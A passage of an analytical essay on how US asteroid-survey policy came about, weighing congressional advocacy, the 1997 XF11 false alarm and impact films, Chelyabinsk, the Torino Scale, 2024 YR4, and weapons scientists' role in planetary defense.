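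It is hard to say how much Dawson's departure mattered. By then the public had also lost interest in the comet, and NASA had advised against the survey. NASA had also turned them down in 1993, when Dawson was still in his job and Brown was still chairman. If Dawson had stayed, he probably couldn't have got the money himself, but he might have got a hearing where someone could have asked NASA why it couldn't find $5 million a year. The campaign had few other supporters to replace him. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the same committee that ten years earlier there had been "very little recognition or support" outside the committee for dealing with the hazard.

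### Access produced studies, not telescopes

These refusals are a serious problem for the inside explanation. Five years after the committee's first order, the scientists had access to Congress, a powerful chairman on their side and two rounds of expert study, and the survey's price was falling, but NASA still would not pay for it. Landis and colleagues write that the network Morrison's committee designed "did not materialize".

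According to Chapman, even in 1998 NASA covered only a quarter of the Spacewatch program's cost, and private donors covered most of the rest. Shoemaker and his wife Carolyn reported receiving nothing from NASA in the year they and David Levy discovered the comet that hit Jupiter. NASA later took public credit for the discovery.

The way Congress handles money explains part of this. The science committee writes authorization bills, which set out what NASA should do and how much it may spend, but other committees write the appropriations bills that provide the money. NASA's managers also have a large say, because they decide what to request and how to divide many of the funds they get. A workshop costs so little that NASA could obey the order to hold one without giving up anything it cared about. A telescope network would have competed for money with missions that had their own supporters.

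Defenders of the inside explanation can answer that the studies were ready when NASA became willing to act. The change began within NASA in May 1997, when its managers and advisers met in Breckenridge, Colorado, and added "Destiny" to the themes of its science program, with the risk of an impact high on the list. The space science office then put the 1-kilometer goal in its strategic plan. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, the acting head of solar system exploration, appointed a panel to review the searches. The panel was due to meet on March 17, and the false alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11 coincidentally came six days before.

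This order of events suggests that NASA was already acting before the false alarm, but experts' arguments weren't the only reason. Chapman says two bright comets, Hyakutake in 1996 and Hale-Bopp in 1997, had also increased the agency's interest. He also reports that the aim brought little new money at first, and that some officials mistakenly believed the existing searches would meet it.

The earlier studies shaped what NASA did, whatever made it willing to act. The 1 km size and the 90% figure were in Morrison's proposal, and the ten-year period was in the House committee's 1994 text. At the May 1998 hearing, Pilcher promised that NASA would pursue the Shoemaker group's goals. He said NASA was following all the group's recommendations except the one for a dedicated 2-meter telescope, because improvements to existing telescopes could do the same work.

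The scientists were also quick to propose the next step. Chapman notes that the subcommittee asked for an action plan at the hearing and had one by June 9, less than three weeks later. In the plan, Southwest Research Institute's *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, the scientists advised Congress to require NASA and the Air Force to agree on their roles and funding by the end of 1998. They even suggested that the science committee use its influence with the committees that oversee the military.

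A rough comparison with the comet suggests that having a plan ready helped in 1998. In 1994 the committee asked for a new plan, and by the time Shoemaker's group delivered it, the public had moved on. In 1998 NASA made its promise about ten weeks after the false alarm. If it had needed to commission a study first, public interest might have faded again. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Morrison's proposal was already available in 1994 and NASA had shown no wish to use it. A ready plan probably helped in 1998 because it was also cheap and NASA's managers had become more willing. The inside explanation accounts well for the program's content but less well for its timing.

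### Rohrabacher and the law of 2005

Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, became the main advocate in the House after Brown lost his chairmanship. He chaired the subcommittee on space. He and Brown used the 1998 hearing to criticize NASA for neglecting the hazard. In October 2002 he held another hearing, on what should follow the 1-kilometer goal. Congress was preoccupied with Iraq, and he told the subcommittee that some objects in space were destructive enough to make Saddam Hussein "look like a benign factor in our lives", though he conceded that Saddam was the more immediate threat.

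By then the survey had steadier funding. Congress had provided $3.5 million in each of the previous two fiscal years, and astronomers had found over 600 of the large objects, according to the briefing paper in the record of that hearing, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (House Committee on Science, 2003). But the survey wasn't designed to find asteroids only a few hundred meters wide, which could still destroy a whole city.

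Rohrabacher sponsored two bills. One, which he named after the astronaut Pete Conrad, offered prizes to amateur astronomers who discovered or tracked near-Earth asteroids. The House passed it the week of the 2002 hearing, where Rohrabacher said that Senator Bill Nelson was interested in offering it in the Senate, according to SpaceRef. The other bill concerned the survey, and he named it after George Brown, who had died in July 1999. As it stood in early 2004, it would have provided $20 million in 2005 and 2006 to search for objects down to 100 meters wide, according to Astronomy.

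Rohrabacher promoted both bills at a conference on planetary defense that February. A scientist had told him that an asteroid impact was about as likely as being dealt a royal flush in Las Vegas, and Rohrabacher said he had been dealt one there.

The Brown bill came back in the next Congress as H.R. 1022. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) records that the committee approved the bill without amendment on June 27, 2005, and recommended that the House pass it. Congress enacted the survey that December as part of a much broader law, the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. A small bill with few devoted supporters has a better chance when it is part of a larger one. The 2005 act set the 140-meter goal, which left out the smallest objects that Rohrabacher's earlier version had covered.

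Popular accounts often say that Congress "mandated" each stage of the search, but the four instructions had very different legal force:

| Date | Instruction | Form | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Hold workshops on finding asteroids and on deflecting them | Report language | Held both |
| July 1994 | Catalog all objects over 1 km wide within ten years, and submit a plan | Committee text, then an amendment to the House version of a NASA bill | Submitted a plan and advised against carrying it out |
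| 1998 | Find 90% of objects over 1 km wide within ten years | Agency goal | Set up a program using existing telescopes |
| December 2005 | Find 90% of objects over 140 meters wide by 2020 | Statute | Continued the search within its existing budget |

The 1990 instruction came from a committee report, not a law, although both Chapman and NASA describe it as part of a bill or an act. Its sentences open with "The Committee believes" and "The Committee therefore directs", which is how committees write in the reports that accompany their bills. An agency can ignore such instructions without breaking the law, but it risks angering the people who oversee it.

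The origin of the 1-kilometer goal causes the most confusion. Landis and colleagues, who work for NASA, call it a 1998 directive from Congress. In October 1998, however, Chapman described it as an aim in NASA's own strategic plan and said the language from the May hearing was still in draft legislation. The House committee's 2002 briefing paper said NASA had developed the goal in response to a 1994 request from Congress. Even Morrison remembered that request as asking for 90% of the objects, although it asked for all of them. The survey's supporters in Congress pressed for years, and NASA eventually adopted the goal itself. This matters for judging the inside explanation, because those supporters would deserve most of the credit if Congress had ordered the survey by law in 1998.

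Only the 2005 instruction was a statute. The scientists' supporters in Congress had gone from requesting a study to passing a law, but the law did not secure new funding either. A National Academies committee found in August 2009 that the administration had not requested any new funds to meet the 140-meter goal and that Congress had not appropriated any.

But a law has an advantage over a helpful staffer because it stays in force after its sponsors leave. In May 2025, nearly twenty years after the act passed, a House subcommittee held a hearing on NASA's progress on the survey the act required, according to Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025).

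## The view that a comet, a false alarm and two films brought it about

By the end of summer 1995, astronomers had drawn up two plans for a survey and NASA had declined to pay for either. Less than three years later, NASA promised Congress that it would carry out a survey. One explanation is that the public became frightened. A comet hit Jupiter in 1994, an astronomer announced in March 1998 that an asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, and two Hollywood films about impacts followed within four months.

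The political scientist Thomas Birkland called such shocks "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). They are sudden, rare events that do harm or show that worse harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at the same time. Another political scientist, John Kingdon, had earlier described "policy windows", short periods in which politicians will take up an idea. In his account, a window opens when people see a problem, someone already has a workable solution and the politics favor acting.

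Both ideas can be checked against the dates. If focusing events produced the asteroid program, NASA should have made its decisions soon after those events and should not have been making the same decisions before them.

### Spots on Jupiter

Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy found Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 by luck early in 1993. It was orbiting Jupiter in pieces, and astronomers soon calculated that these would hit the planet in July 1994, so observatories had time to prepare. The impacts made headlines around the world for a week. They left black spots as large as Earth in Jupiter's atmosphere, which Chapman says people could easily see with small backyard telescopes. The World Wide Web, then a novelty, carried pictures from the Hubble telescope and the South Pole.

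The danger to Earth had not changed, and comets and asteroids hit Jupiter at least a thousand times as often as they hit Earth. Until then, the evidence for large impacts had been old craters and a layer of clay, but now people had watched some happen. Chapman thinks this turned the hazard "from a theoretical curiosity into a very distinct possibility" in the public mind.

The House science committee asked NASA for a new survey plan before the last piece of the comet had hit Jupiter. But it had also asked for one in 1990, when there was no comet to prompt it. George Brown already wanted a survey, and the impacts gave him a good opportunity to ask again.

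The comet may even have slowed the plan down, because Shoemaker had too much to do in the months after his comet hit Jupiter. By the time his group reported, the public had lost interest, so in Kingdon's terms the window had closed before the solution was ready. The plan lay unused for nearly three years.

Chapman nevertheless believes that the whole subject might have languished without the comet, but funding languished even with it. His view is easier to defend if the comet's effect was gradual, making officials less embarrassed to talk about asteroids, since an effect of that kind would not show up in the dates.

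### The giggle factor

Embarrassment was an obstacle, which campaigners called the giggle factor. The press was already mocking Vice President Dan Quayle when he expressed concern about asteroids in a speech to the AIAA, the aerospace engineers' society. Columnists and humorists made fun of him for it. According to Chapman, Quayle was reportedly angry with Pete Worden, the space council staff member who had arranged the speech. Other politicians could see that they risked ridicule if they raised the subject.

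The press was hard on the campaigners in 1992. The organizers of NASA's Los Alamos workshop on intercepting asteroids kept reporters out, which made them more suspicious. A *Wall Street Journal* headline read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!", and the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh took up the subject.

That autumn the astronomers embarrassed themselves with a false alarm in which the weapons laboratories played no part. Brian Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which collected asteroid observations from around the world. While talking to a *Boston Globe* reporter, he made a rough calculation that Comet Swift-Tuttle had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth early in the 22nd century. He repeated this to the *New York Times*, which asked Chapman what would happen if the comet hit and printed his answer alongside Marsden's odds. Then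 Don Yeomans, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), showed that Earth was safe. *Newsweek* featured the two men's public argument in its cover story on the hazard.

Chapman suggests that fear of ridicule may have been one reason NASA did so little in these years, though he was guessing at other people's motives. The other reasons he gives are that Wesley Huntress lacked interest and that other parts of the agency were happy to leave the subject to the Defense Department.

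### March 11 and 12, 1998

By the start of March 1998, NASA had put the 1-kilometer goal in its strategic plan but had no new money for it. In May, Chapman told Congress the goal was "as-yet-unfunded".

Jim Scotti had discovered the asteroid 1997 XF11, which was between 1 and 2 km wide, from Kitt Peak in Arizona in December. By February, Marsden had calculated that it would pass Earth in October 2028 at about twice the Moon's distance. New observations in early March reduced his best estimate of the distance to 46,000 km. On the afternoon of March 11, he announced this in a circular to the world's observatories, without checking with anyone outside his center. He also wrote a press statement saying that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". Within half an hour, the press officer of the American Astronomical Society had emailed the statement to science journalists.

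Marsden gave no odds, but other astronomers worked them out from his figures by comparing the size of Earth with the size of the region through which the asteroid might pass. They got a chance of impact of at least 1 in 1,000, which is very high for an object that might end civilization.

This calculation treated the region as a circle, but it was a very thin strip, more than a thousand times as long as it was wide. Astronomers usually know an asteroid's path much better than they know how far along it the asteroid will be on a given date. No part of the strip touched Earth, so the asteroid would miss. Paul Chodas of JPL tried to calculate the odds of an impact that evening, but they were below 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>, too small for his computer to represent. His colleague Yeomans wrote to other astronomers that the odds were zero.

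Two colleagues asked Marsden that night to send out the JPL result, and he refused. Chapman called the next day and begged him to compare notes with Yeomans, without success. Early that afternoon Eleanor Helin, also at JPL, reported that she had found the asteroid in photographs taken in 1990. Using those positions, Marsden and JPL both calculated that it would miss Earth by nearly a million kilometers. Marsden's correction came too late for the evening news, and the *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!" the next morning.

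Most reports credited the old films with showing that the asteroid would miss in 2028. Chapman calls this a myth, because observations available since late December were enough to show it. Nobody had done the calculation because nobody had the job of doing it. Marsden later pointed out that the films did rule out a collision in a later year. Without them, he and Chodas agreed, there was about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the close pass in 2028 would bend the asteroid's path toward a collision in 2037 or 2040.

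JPL's *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018) gives a kinder account of Marsden, in which journalists misunderstood a message meant for a small group of astronomers. But Marsden had written a statement for journalists, and Chapman thinks the headlines reflected it fairly. Chapman is not a neutral witness, because he took part in the quarrel and plainly disliked how Marsden had behaved. JPL agrees with him on the main point, that the asteroid was never going to hit in 2028.

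### What could have caused what

NASA's panel on the existing searches met in Houston on March 17, as planned, and added the false alarm to its agenda. Attendees argued that about $4 million a year might be enough to reach NASA's goal, though in twenty years instead of ten. *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet, opened on May 8. The House held its hearing on May 21. *Armageddon*, a film about an asteroid, opened on July 1. On July 14 NASA announced a Near-Earth Object Program Office at JPL, with Yeomans as its head.

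In a history he wrote that October, Chapman put the hearing just before the release of both films, but *Deep Impact* was already out. At the hearing he had said he believed the film had "already taken in more money at the box office" than the entire survey would cost.

| Step | Could the false alarm have caused it? | Could the films have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA puts the 1-kilometer goal in its strategic plan (by early 1998) | No | No, neither was out |
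| NASA appoints the March 17 panel (early 1998) | No, though it changed the agenda | No |
| NASA doubles its search budget to $3 million (by May 21) | Yes, probably | *Deep Impact* perhaps added some pressure |
| House hearing (May 21) | Yes | *Deep Impact* may have helped |
| NASA announces the program office (July 14) | Yes | *Deep Impact* possibly; *Armageddon* almost certainly not |

The goal and the panel are the best evidence against this view, because NASA had settled on both before anything frightening happened. The only new fiction that came early enough to have influenced NASA was *Asteroid*, an NBC miniseries. It was part of a burst of television about impacts in the spring of 1997, around the time NASA's managers met in Breckenridge and took up the subject. But critics panned it, and Chapman attributes NASA's growing interest to the bright comets of 1996 and 1997 instead.

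Those comets were also focusing events of a sort, but mild ones, because neither was going to hit Earth and people went out to admire Hale-Bopp.

The false alarm is much more likely to have led to the money and the hearing. According to Chapman, asteroid impacts became the second most common subject on which the public contacted NASA's administrator, Dan Goldin, after the false alarm. Several astronomers who searched for asteroids publicly praised Marsden for his announcement, saying the attention might bring them funding.

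House staff hastily arranged the hearing after the false alarm. *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memorandum on the hearing, records that Dana Rohrabacher scolded the agency for failing to fund the search at the level Shoemaker's group had recommended. He said NASA had no trouble finding $50 million for the vice president's project to send pictures of Earth into people's living rooms. Ralph Hall, a Texas Democrat, asked whether it would take a calamity for anyone to take the threat seriously, and said the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action. Carl Pilcher of NASA admitted that the agency's search funding had been inadequate for its own goal and said NASA had now doubled it. The memorandum mentions neither the false alarm nor the films, so it doesn't show which of them the members had in mind.

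The extra money was tiny. Gregory Canavan, a physicist from Los Alamos, told the members that even the doubled budget was a third to a half too low. A year later, Chapman reported that only about $700,000 of new money was said to be available for 2000. On these figures, a scare that dominated the world's news for a day brought the asteroid searches between $0.7 million and $1.5 million more a year.

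The program office is the step that the false alarm best explains. Its job was to calculate orbits and coordinate the searchers, and nobody had been doing either properly in March. NASA officials had also learned that a prediction of catastrophe could take them by surprise. Chapman thought they were now more worried about predictions than about small impacts. NASA announced the office only two weeks after *Armageddon* came out, which is very little time for a federal agency to set one up.

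### What the films changed

Chapman thought the science in *Deep Impact* was fairly good. Its makers had hired the Shoemakers and another planetary scientist, Josh Colwell, and Chapman found few errors. The worst comes at the end, when astronauts blow up the larger piece of the comet close to Earth and people below enjoy a fireworks display, although the debris should have caused a mass extinction. He thought *Armageddon* was preposterous in almost every respect, starting with an asteroid the size of Texas that nobody notices until a few weeks before it is due to hit.

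The campaigners advised on *Deep Impact*, so the film was partly a result of their work. Fiction had also influenced science much earlier, when the astronomers took the name Spaceguard from Arthur C. Clarke. But a story about an impact does not produce a program unless people are ready to use the story. No government started a survey because of Clarke's novel or *Lucifer's Hammer*, both published in the 1970s, or the 1979 film *Meteor*.

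The films of 1998 probably made people more aware of asteroids. A few months after they came out, Chapman wrote that few people could still be unaware of the threat. By 2003 he said that most of the world had never heard of it, and that it still seemed like fiction to those who had. He cited no poll for either claim, and he may have been thinking of Americans in the first and of everyone in the second.

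The films' effect on the giggle factor is harder to determine. Ridicule had already weakened enough for Pilcher to set up his panel before either film opened. At the hearing in May, members of both parties criticized NASA for doing too little, but *Deep Impact* had been showing for almost two weeks by then and may have influenced them. Because an asteroid program now invited jokes about Bruce Willis, a blockbuster could also make officials more nervous about the subject.

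*Don't Look Up* (2021) came too late to have influenced DART, which NASA launched in November 2021, a month before the film reached Netflix. In this satire, two astronomers find a comet heading for Earth and can't get the president or the television hosts to take it seriously. Its director, Adam McKay, meant the comet to stand for climate change. Support for asteroid monitoring did not grow between the Pew polls of 2018 and 2023. Two polls five years apart can't isolate the effect of one film, but they give no reason to think it raised support.

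### Chelyabinsk

The asteroid that burst over Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013 fits Birkland's definition better than anything that happened in the 1990s. It exploded with the energy of about half a megaton of TNT, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review Borzych (2025) carried out for NASA. Dashboard cameras filmed it, and people could watch the footage within hours.

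Congress reacted quickly to Chelyabinsk. The House science committee held hearings on March 19 and April 10, and NASA's budget for finding asteroids roughly doubled, from about $20 million in 2013 to about $40 million in 2014. But the budget had already grown about fivefold between 2009 and 2012, from under $4 million, in years without a damaging impact. Chelyabinsk therefore did not start the rise, as a textbook focusing event would have, though it probably helped to keep it going.

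The Chelyabinsk blast was also a poor argument for what the campaigners wanted. The 140-meter goal covers objects at least seven times as wide as the one that exploded there, and a survey designed to meet that goal would miss most objects as small as Chelyabinsk's. For a 20-meter object, a few days' warning and advice to stay away from windows would help people more than a catalog would.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), through which observatories and space agencies share data and issue warnings, received its charter in 2013, after the blast, but diplomats and scientists had already been discussing such a network at the United Nations for years. NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, almost three years after the blast. NASA's inspector general had reviewed the asteroid program in September 2014, and that review is at least as likely as the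 blast to have led to the office.

### A scale for false alarms

Astronomers expected warnings to far outnumber impacts. "Predictions themselves will be the consequential events, not actual impacts," Chapman wrote in 1999. When astronomers find a new asteroid, they know its orbit only roughly, and ruling out a collision can take weeks or years of observation. In the meantime, they can announce a possible collision that will probably be ruled out, or keep quiet and look as though they are hiding something.

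Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa tried to do better than Marsden. Early in 1999 he calculated that the asteroid 1999 AN10 had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth several decades after a close pass in 2027. He sent his paper to colleagues for checking, waited two weeks and then posted it on his website without announcing it. In mid-April Benny Peiser, who ran an internet forum on impacts, found the paper and accused the astronomers of a cover-up. Newspapers around the world then reported the one-in-a-billion chance.

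At a workshop in Turin that June, Milani presented another asteroid. On the first day he put up a slide covered with an opaque sheet and told his colleagues that the asteroid on it might hit Earth on a particular date in the next century. He asked them to agree on rules for announcing possible impacts and promised to follow them. On the last day, he applied their rules and uncovered the slide. The asteroid was a couple of hundred meters wide and had less than a 1 in a million chance of hitting Earth, so the new rules did not even require a formal review.

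The same workshop endorsed the Torino Scale, devised by Richard Binzel of MIT. It rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by how likely they are to hit and how much energy they would release. A large asteroid can reach level 1 even if it is very unlikely to hit. For asteroids a kilometer wide, Binzel set the threshold at 1 in a million, a tenth of the chance that some asteroid of that size or larger will hit in any given year. A wrong calculation can still produce a wrong rating. On Binzel's original five-point version, 1997 XF11 would have scored an alarming 3.5, because Marsden's figures implied odds of 1 in 1,000.

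The new procedures got a serious test in December 2004. The monitoring systems briefly gave Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 meters wide, about a 1 in 38 chance of hitting Earth in 2029, and it reached level 4. More observations then ruled out that impact.

### Why the odds go up before they go down

Even when calculated correctly, the odds of an impact often rise for a while before they fall to zero, which makes a harmless asteroid seem increasingly dangerous. D'Abramo (2010) explains in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* that each observation shrinks the range of orbits the asteroid might be on. The orbits that lead to a collision make up a growing share of that range until an observation rules them out.

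As a simplified example, suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the encounter form a line through Earth, and all are equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km across.

1. If the line is 2.5 million km long, Earth covers 0.5% of it, so the chance of an impact is 0.5%.
2. New observations cut the line to 1.27 million km. Earth is still on it, and the chance is now 1%.
3. More observations cut it to 410,000 km, a little more than the distance to the Moon. The chance is 3.1%.
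4. The next observations cut it to 200,000 km, and Earth is no longer on it. The chance is zero.

If the asteroid were going to hit, the first three steps would look the same, and the odds would then climb toward 100%. A rise from 1% to 3% is therefore no reason to expect 10% next week. If 300 asteroids each have a 1% chance of hitting, about three of them will hit. When new observations rule out 200, those three are among the remaining 100, each of which now has a 3% chance even though its course hasn't changed.

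D'Abramo also proposes a different estimate of the chance of impact, to calm people down. He divides the number of asteroids of a given size that hit Earth each year by the number that the monitoring systems newly list as possible impactors. For an asteroid the size of Apophis, he gets less than 1 in a million, and he thinks this is a better early guide than the 1 in 38 the systems calculated.

This is a good answer to a headline reporting only that astronomers have added another asteroid to their list, but a bad answer to Apophis's odds of 1 in 38. The systems list hundreds of new asteroids a year, nearly all with minute odds, and D'Abramo's average leaves out the information that made Apophis unusual. If astronomers calculate the odds correctly, about one in 38 asteroids that reach such odds will hit.

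### 2024 YR4

On December 27, 2024, a half-meter telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed Earth two days earlier. Three centers, at JPL, the European Space Agency (ESA) and in Italy, calculate impact odds independently, and they compared results before publishing. All three found a small chance that the asteroid would hit Earth on December 22, 2032.

| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | What happened |
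|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | About 0.05% | Discovery |
| January 29, 2025 | 1.3% | IAWN sends out a warning |
| February 18 | 3.1% | The odds peak |
| February 19 | About half that | ESA adds observations from a very large telescope in Chile |
| February 20 | Below 1% | The odds fall under the threshold for warnings |
| February 24 | 0.004% | IAWN issues its last notice |

IAWN must notify governments when an asteroid's chance of impact reaches 1%. According to Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, the result was the first formal notice of its kind that the UN's space office had sent to all member states. The asteroid had reached level 3 on the Torino Scale, the highest rating since Apophis. At the peak, CNN (2025) called it "the riskiest asteroid ever detected", comparing its odds of impact with the 2.7% that Apophis had reached. But Apophis had scored a 4, and it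 is more than five times as wide, so its mass is well over a hundred times as great.

IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* records that on February 4, two weeks before the chance of impact peaked, the experts thought it would probably drop below 0.1%. They also warned that a significant chance might remain when the asteroid became too faint to see in April. It would not come near Earth again until 2028, so governments might have had to wait three years for an answer. But ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that observations from the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope halved the odds in a day, and that further observations ruled out nearly all the remaining collision orbits. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) said the asteroid had no significant potential to hit Earth in the next century.

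Binzel told a reporter, in *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*, almost exactly what Yeomans had told his colleagues in 1998. But Marsden's announcement was a mistake that anyone with the right software could have shown to be wrong that afternoon, whereas the 3.1% impact probability for 2024 YR4 was reasonable on the evidence available on February 18. Apophis and 2024 YR4 are the only asteroids to have reached level 3 or higher on the Torino Scale in the past 25 years, and even at their peak odds there was about a 94% chance that both would miss.

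Astronomers took longer to rule out an impact on the Moon. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) still put the chance of one in 2032 at 1.7%. Webb telescope observations from February 2026 ruled it out, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026).

NASA had Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship in its planetary defense office, review its handling of the case. He interviewed 36 experts and went through 900 emails. He calls the effort a success, which is not surprising since the responsible office ordered the review, but his evidence is good. At least 63 observatories and instruments published more than 500 observations. They did this while wildfires near Los Angeles destroyed the homes of 150 JPL employees and forced the laboratory to shut down its server. A new administration that didn't know the notification rules also took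 office just as the odds of impact were nearing 1%.

The alarm had a much less obvious effect on politics. A House subcommittee held its hearing on NASA's planetary defense strategy less than three months after the last notice, but the Space Foundation describes it as a general review of the strategy and the country's preparedness. In 1998, a one-day mistake had helped bring about a hearing, a larger budget and a new office. By 2025 the offices already existed, and their staff followed a procedure to deal with a real 3% chance of impact.

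Borzych reports that the Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can now. Some of these will have worrying odds of hitting Earth for a few weeks, so warnings will probably become more common. The public may learn to ignore them, and campaigners who hope that the next warning will win them money may find that it doesn't make the front page.

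## The view that it served astronomers and weapons laboratories

Since 1992, critics of the asteroid campaign have argued that people who can raise money by giving warnings have a reason to give more of them. The critics had evidence to cite. The Cold War had just ended, and some physicists who had spent their careers on nuclear bombs and missile defense, and were now losing their projects, proposed using the same technologies against asteroids. Even the field's name has a military origin. According to Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*, the term "planetary defense" comes from a study of how the United States could keep the "high ground" in space. Lindley Johnson, an Air Force officer who wrote about asteroids for the military in those years, later ran NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office. Astronomers also stood to benefit, since their own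 studies of the danger had concluded that more telescopes were needed.

### Three days at Los Alamos

The critics' best evidence is the workshop on intercepting asteroids that the House science committee had requested along with Morrison's telescope study. NASA sponsored it, and the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, hosted it on January 14–16, 1992. The participants discussed how to track, land on, irradiate, deflect or destroy an approaching object, according to the laboratory's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop*.

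John Rather of NASA ran the workshop and kept reporters out. He invited many former colleagues from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two main American weapons laboratories, and added a few astronomers at the last minute. Morrison (2003), one of those astronomers, described the meeting in notes he published after the death of Edward Teller, its dominant figure. Teller had played a leading part in inventing the hydrogen bomb and had lobbied for the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the American program to shoot down enemy missiles.

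The meeting opened with a 1990 report on very small asteroids, *Cosmic Bombardment II. Intercepting the Bomblets Cost-Efficiently*, by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood and his Livermore colleagues Hyde and Ishikawa. Wood claimed that anything more than 4 meters wide would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact. He thought this happened about once a year, and that the average annual toll was hundreds of deaths and $60 million in property damage.

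Anyone could check this against the record of past deaths. Hundreds of deaths a year would add up to tens of thousands in a century, but Morrison's committee did not know of a single fully documented death. The astronomers also knew that stony objects only 4 meters across break up high in the air. The Chelyabinsk asteroid, which had roughly a hundred times the mass, later did the same.

The mistake mattered because the defense depends on the asteroid's size. Unlike a kilometer-wide asteroid, a 4-meter rock can't be seen until just before it arrives, so stopping it would require interceptors waiting on launch pads, much as missile defense would. Morrison and the other astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that Wood's asteroids were about as big as an intercontinental missile.

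Morrison and Shoemaker told the first session that small asteroids don't reach the ground. Nobody asked a question, so the two men assumed they had made their point. Then speaker after speaker from the laboratories explained how to shoot down 4-meter asteroids. Some of them would discuss other ideas only in private, and Morrison suspected that deference to Teller discouraged open argument.

Other speakers proposed destroying larger asteroids. One plan was to send a string of nuclear warheads a fraction of a second apart, each deepening the hole made by the one before, until a big bomb could go off at the center. Teller suggested using a single bomb at the surface. He said the larger asteroids would need a bomb a million times as powerful as any yet developed.

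The weapons scientists had a reasonable argument for considering nuclear explosives. Time's *Look Out*, an article from early 1993, reports their figures for deflecting a 2 km object, which are about 1 megaton if a bomb reaches it 150 million km from Earth and 100 megatons at a tenth of that distance. For a large comet that appears a few months before impact, only a nuclear explosive would be powerful enough. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who oversaw the workshop's report, complained that people who disliked talking about such energies "wanted to ignore the problem". The figures also support the survey, because an asteroid found early needs a much smaller explosion, or none.

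### What the workshop did to the survey

The *San Jose Mercury News* investigated the closed sessions, and the physicist Robert Park wrote an opinion piece for the *New York Times*. Participants leaked complaints that Star Wars scientists were using asteroids to save their jobs. Chapman asked the organizers not to list him as an author of the report. Opponents of nuclear weapons spent the summer trying to keep any mention of a nuclear defense out of the report, which did not appear until November. By then, according to Canavan, the false alarm over Comet Swift-Tuttle had softened the disagreement.

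Teller also wanted to practice by exploding a bomb at an asteroid. All this was bad for Morrison's telescopes because Congress had asked for the two studies together. A person who heard that scientists wanted to protect Earth from asteroids might reasonably think they wanted hydrogen bombs in space. Chapman thinks the controversy over Teller's ideas is partly why NASA would have almost nothing to do with the subject.

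The quarrel can't have been the whole reason for NASA's reluctance to fund a survey. NASA's head of space science preferred basic research, and the agency turned down Shoemaker's cheaper survey in 1995, when the quarrel had largely died down. The military connection eventually helped the survey, too. *Preparing for Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 1995) notes that Congress had told NASA to plan the search in coordination with the Defense Department. By mid-1998, a military-backed program in New Mexico called LINEAR was making more than half of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects. Pete Worden, who had worked on the Star Wars missile defense program, also helped astronomers get money for their searches. Critics can fairly say that asteroids gave the military a new role, though much of that role was running telescopes.

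### Whether the story led to the weapons

Felicity Mellor of Imperial College London made a subtler criticism, which does not assume that anyone acted out of greed. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), she argued that astronomers described impacts through stories in which technology saves humanity. Such stories depend on a weapon at the end, so telling them drew the astronomers toward the people who had weapons. The paper's subtitle refers to "the legitimization of war in space".

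Much of the record fits this view. After the meeting at Los Alamos, astronomers kept meeting weapons scientists, in Sicily, Colorado, Russia and California, and Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller. Shoemaker suggested to *Time* that the United States and Russia could keep a few of the missiles they were dismantling and modify them to intercept asteroids. According to Chapman, the *New York Times* reported in 1996 that Chinese officials opposed signing a nuclear test ban because the weapons might be useful against asteroids. Whatever the astronomers had intended, a government was using the asteroid hazard to justify keeping bombs.

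But there is a simpler reason people considered nuclear explosives, which is that they carry the most energy. People had been proposing to use them on asteroids since 1967, long before the Star Wars missile defense program, and the Snowmass workshop discussed them in 1981.

The best test of Mellor's argument is a meeting in Erice, Sicily, in the spring of 1993. Worden organized it and, unlike Rather, invited reporters and critics of Star Wars. The participants easily agreed that the threat was real and that the world should build something like the Spaceguard survey. Then Teller insisted that they endorse nuclear experiments on real asteroids, arguing that engineers had to learn how to do it before an emergency and that getting countries to agree would be even harder than solving the technical problems. Worden, Shoemaker and all the Spaceguard astronomers there opposed him. They compromised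 on a statement that "many of us" thought building and testing such systems could wait until a specific threat appeared. Morrison says "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller.

Morrison had an interest in remembering the astronomers as restrained, but the Erice statement supports him on the main point. Mellor is right if she means only that astronomers became willing to work with weapons scientists. The statement is strong evidence against the further claim that they came to support building the weapons. Still, it recommended continuing to study deflection, and the reason it gave for waiting was that the technology would improve. It did not mention Carl Sagan's greatest worry, that someone might misuse the technology.

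### The deflection dilemma

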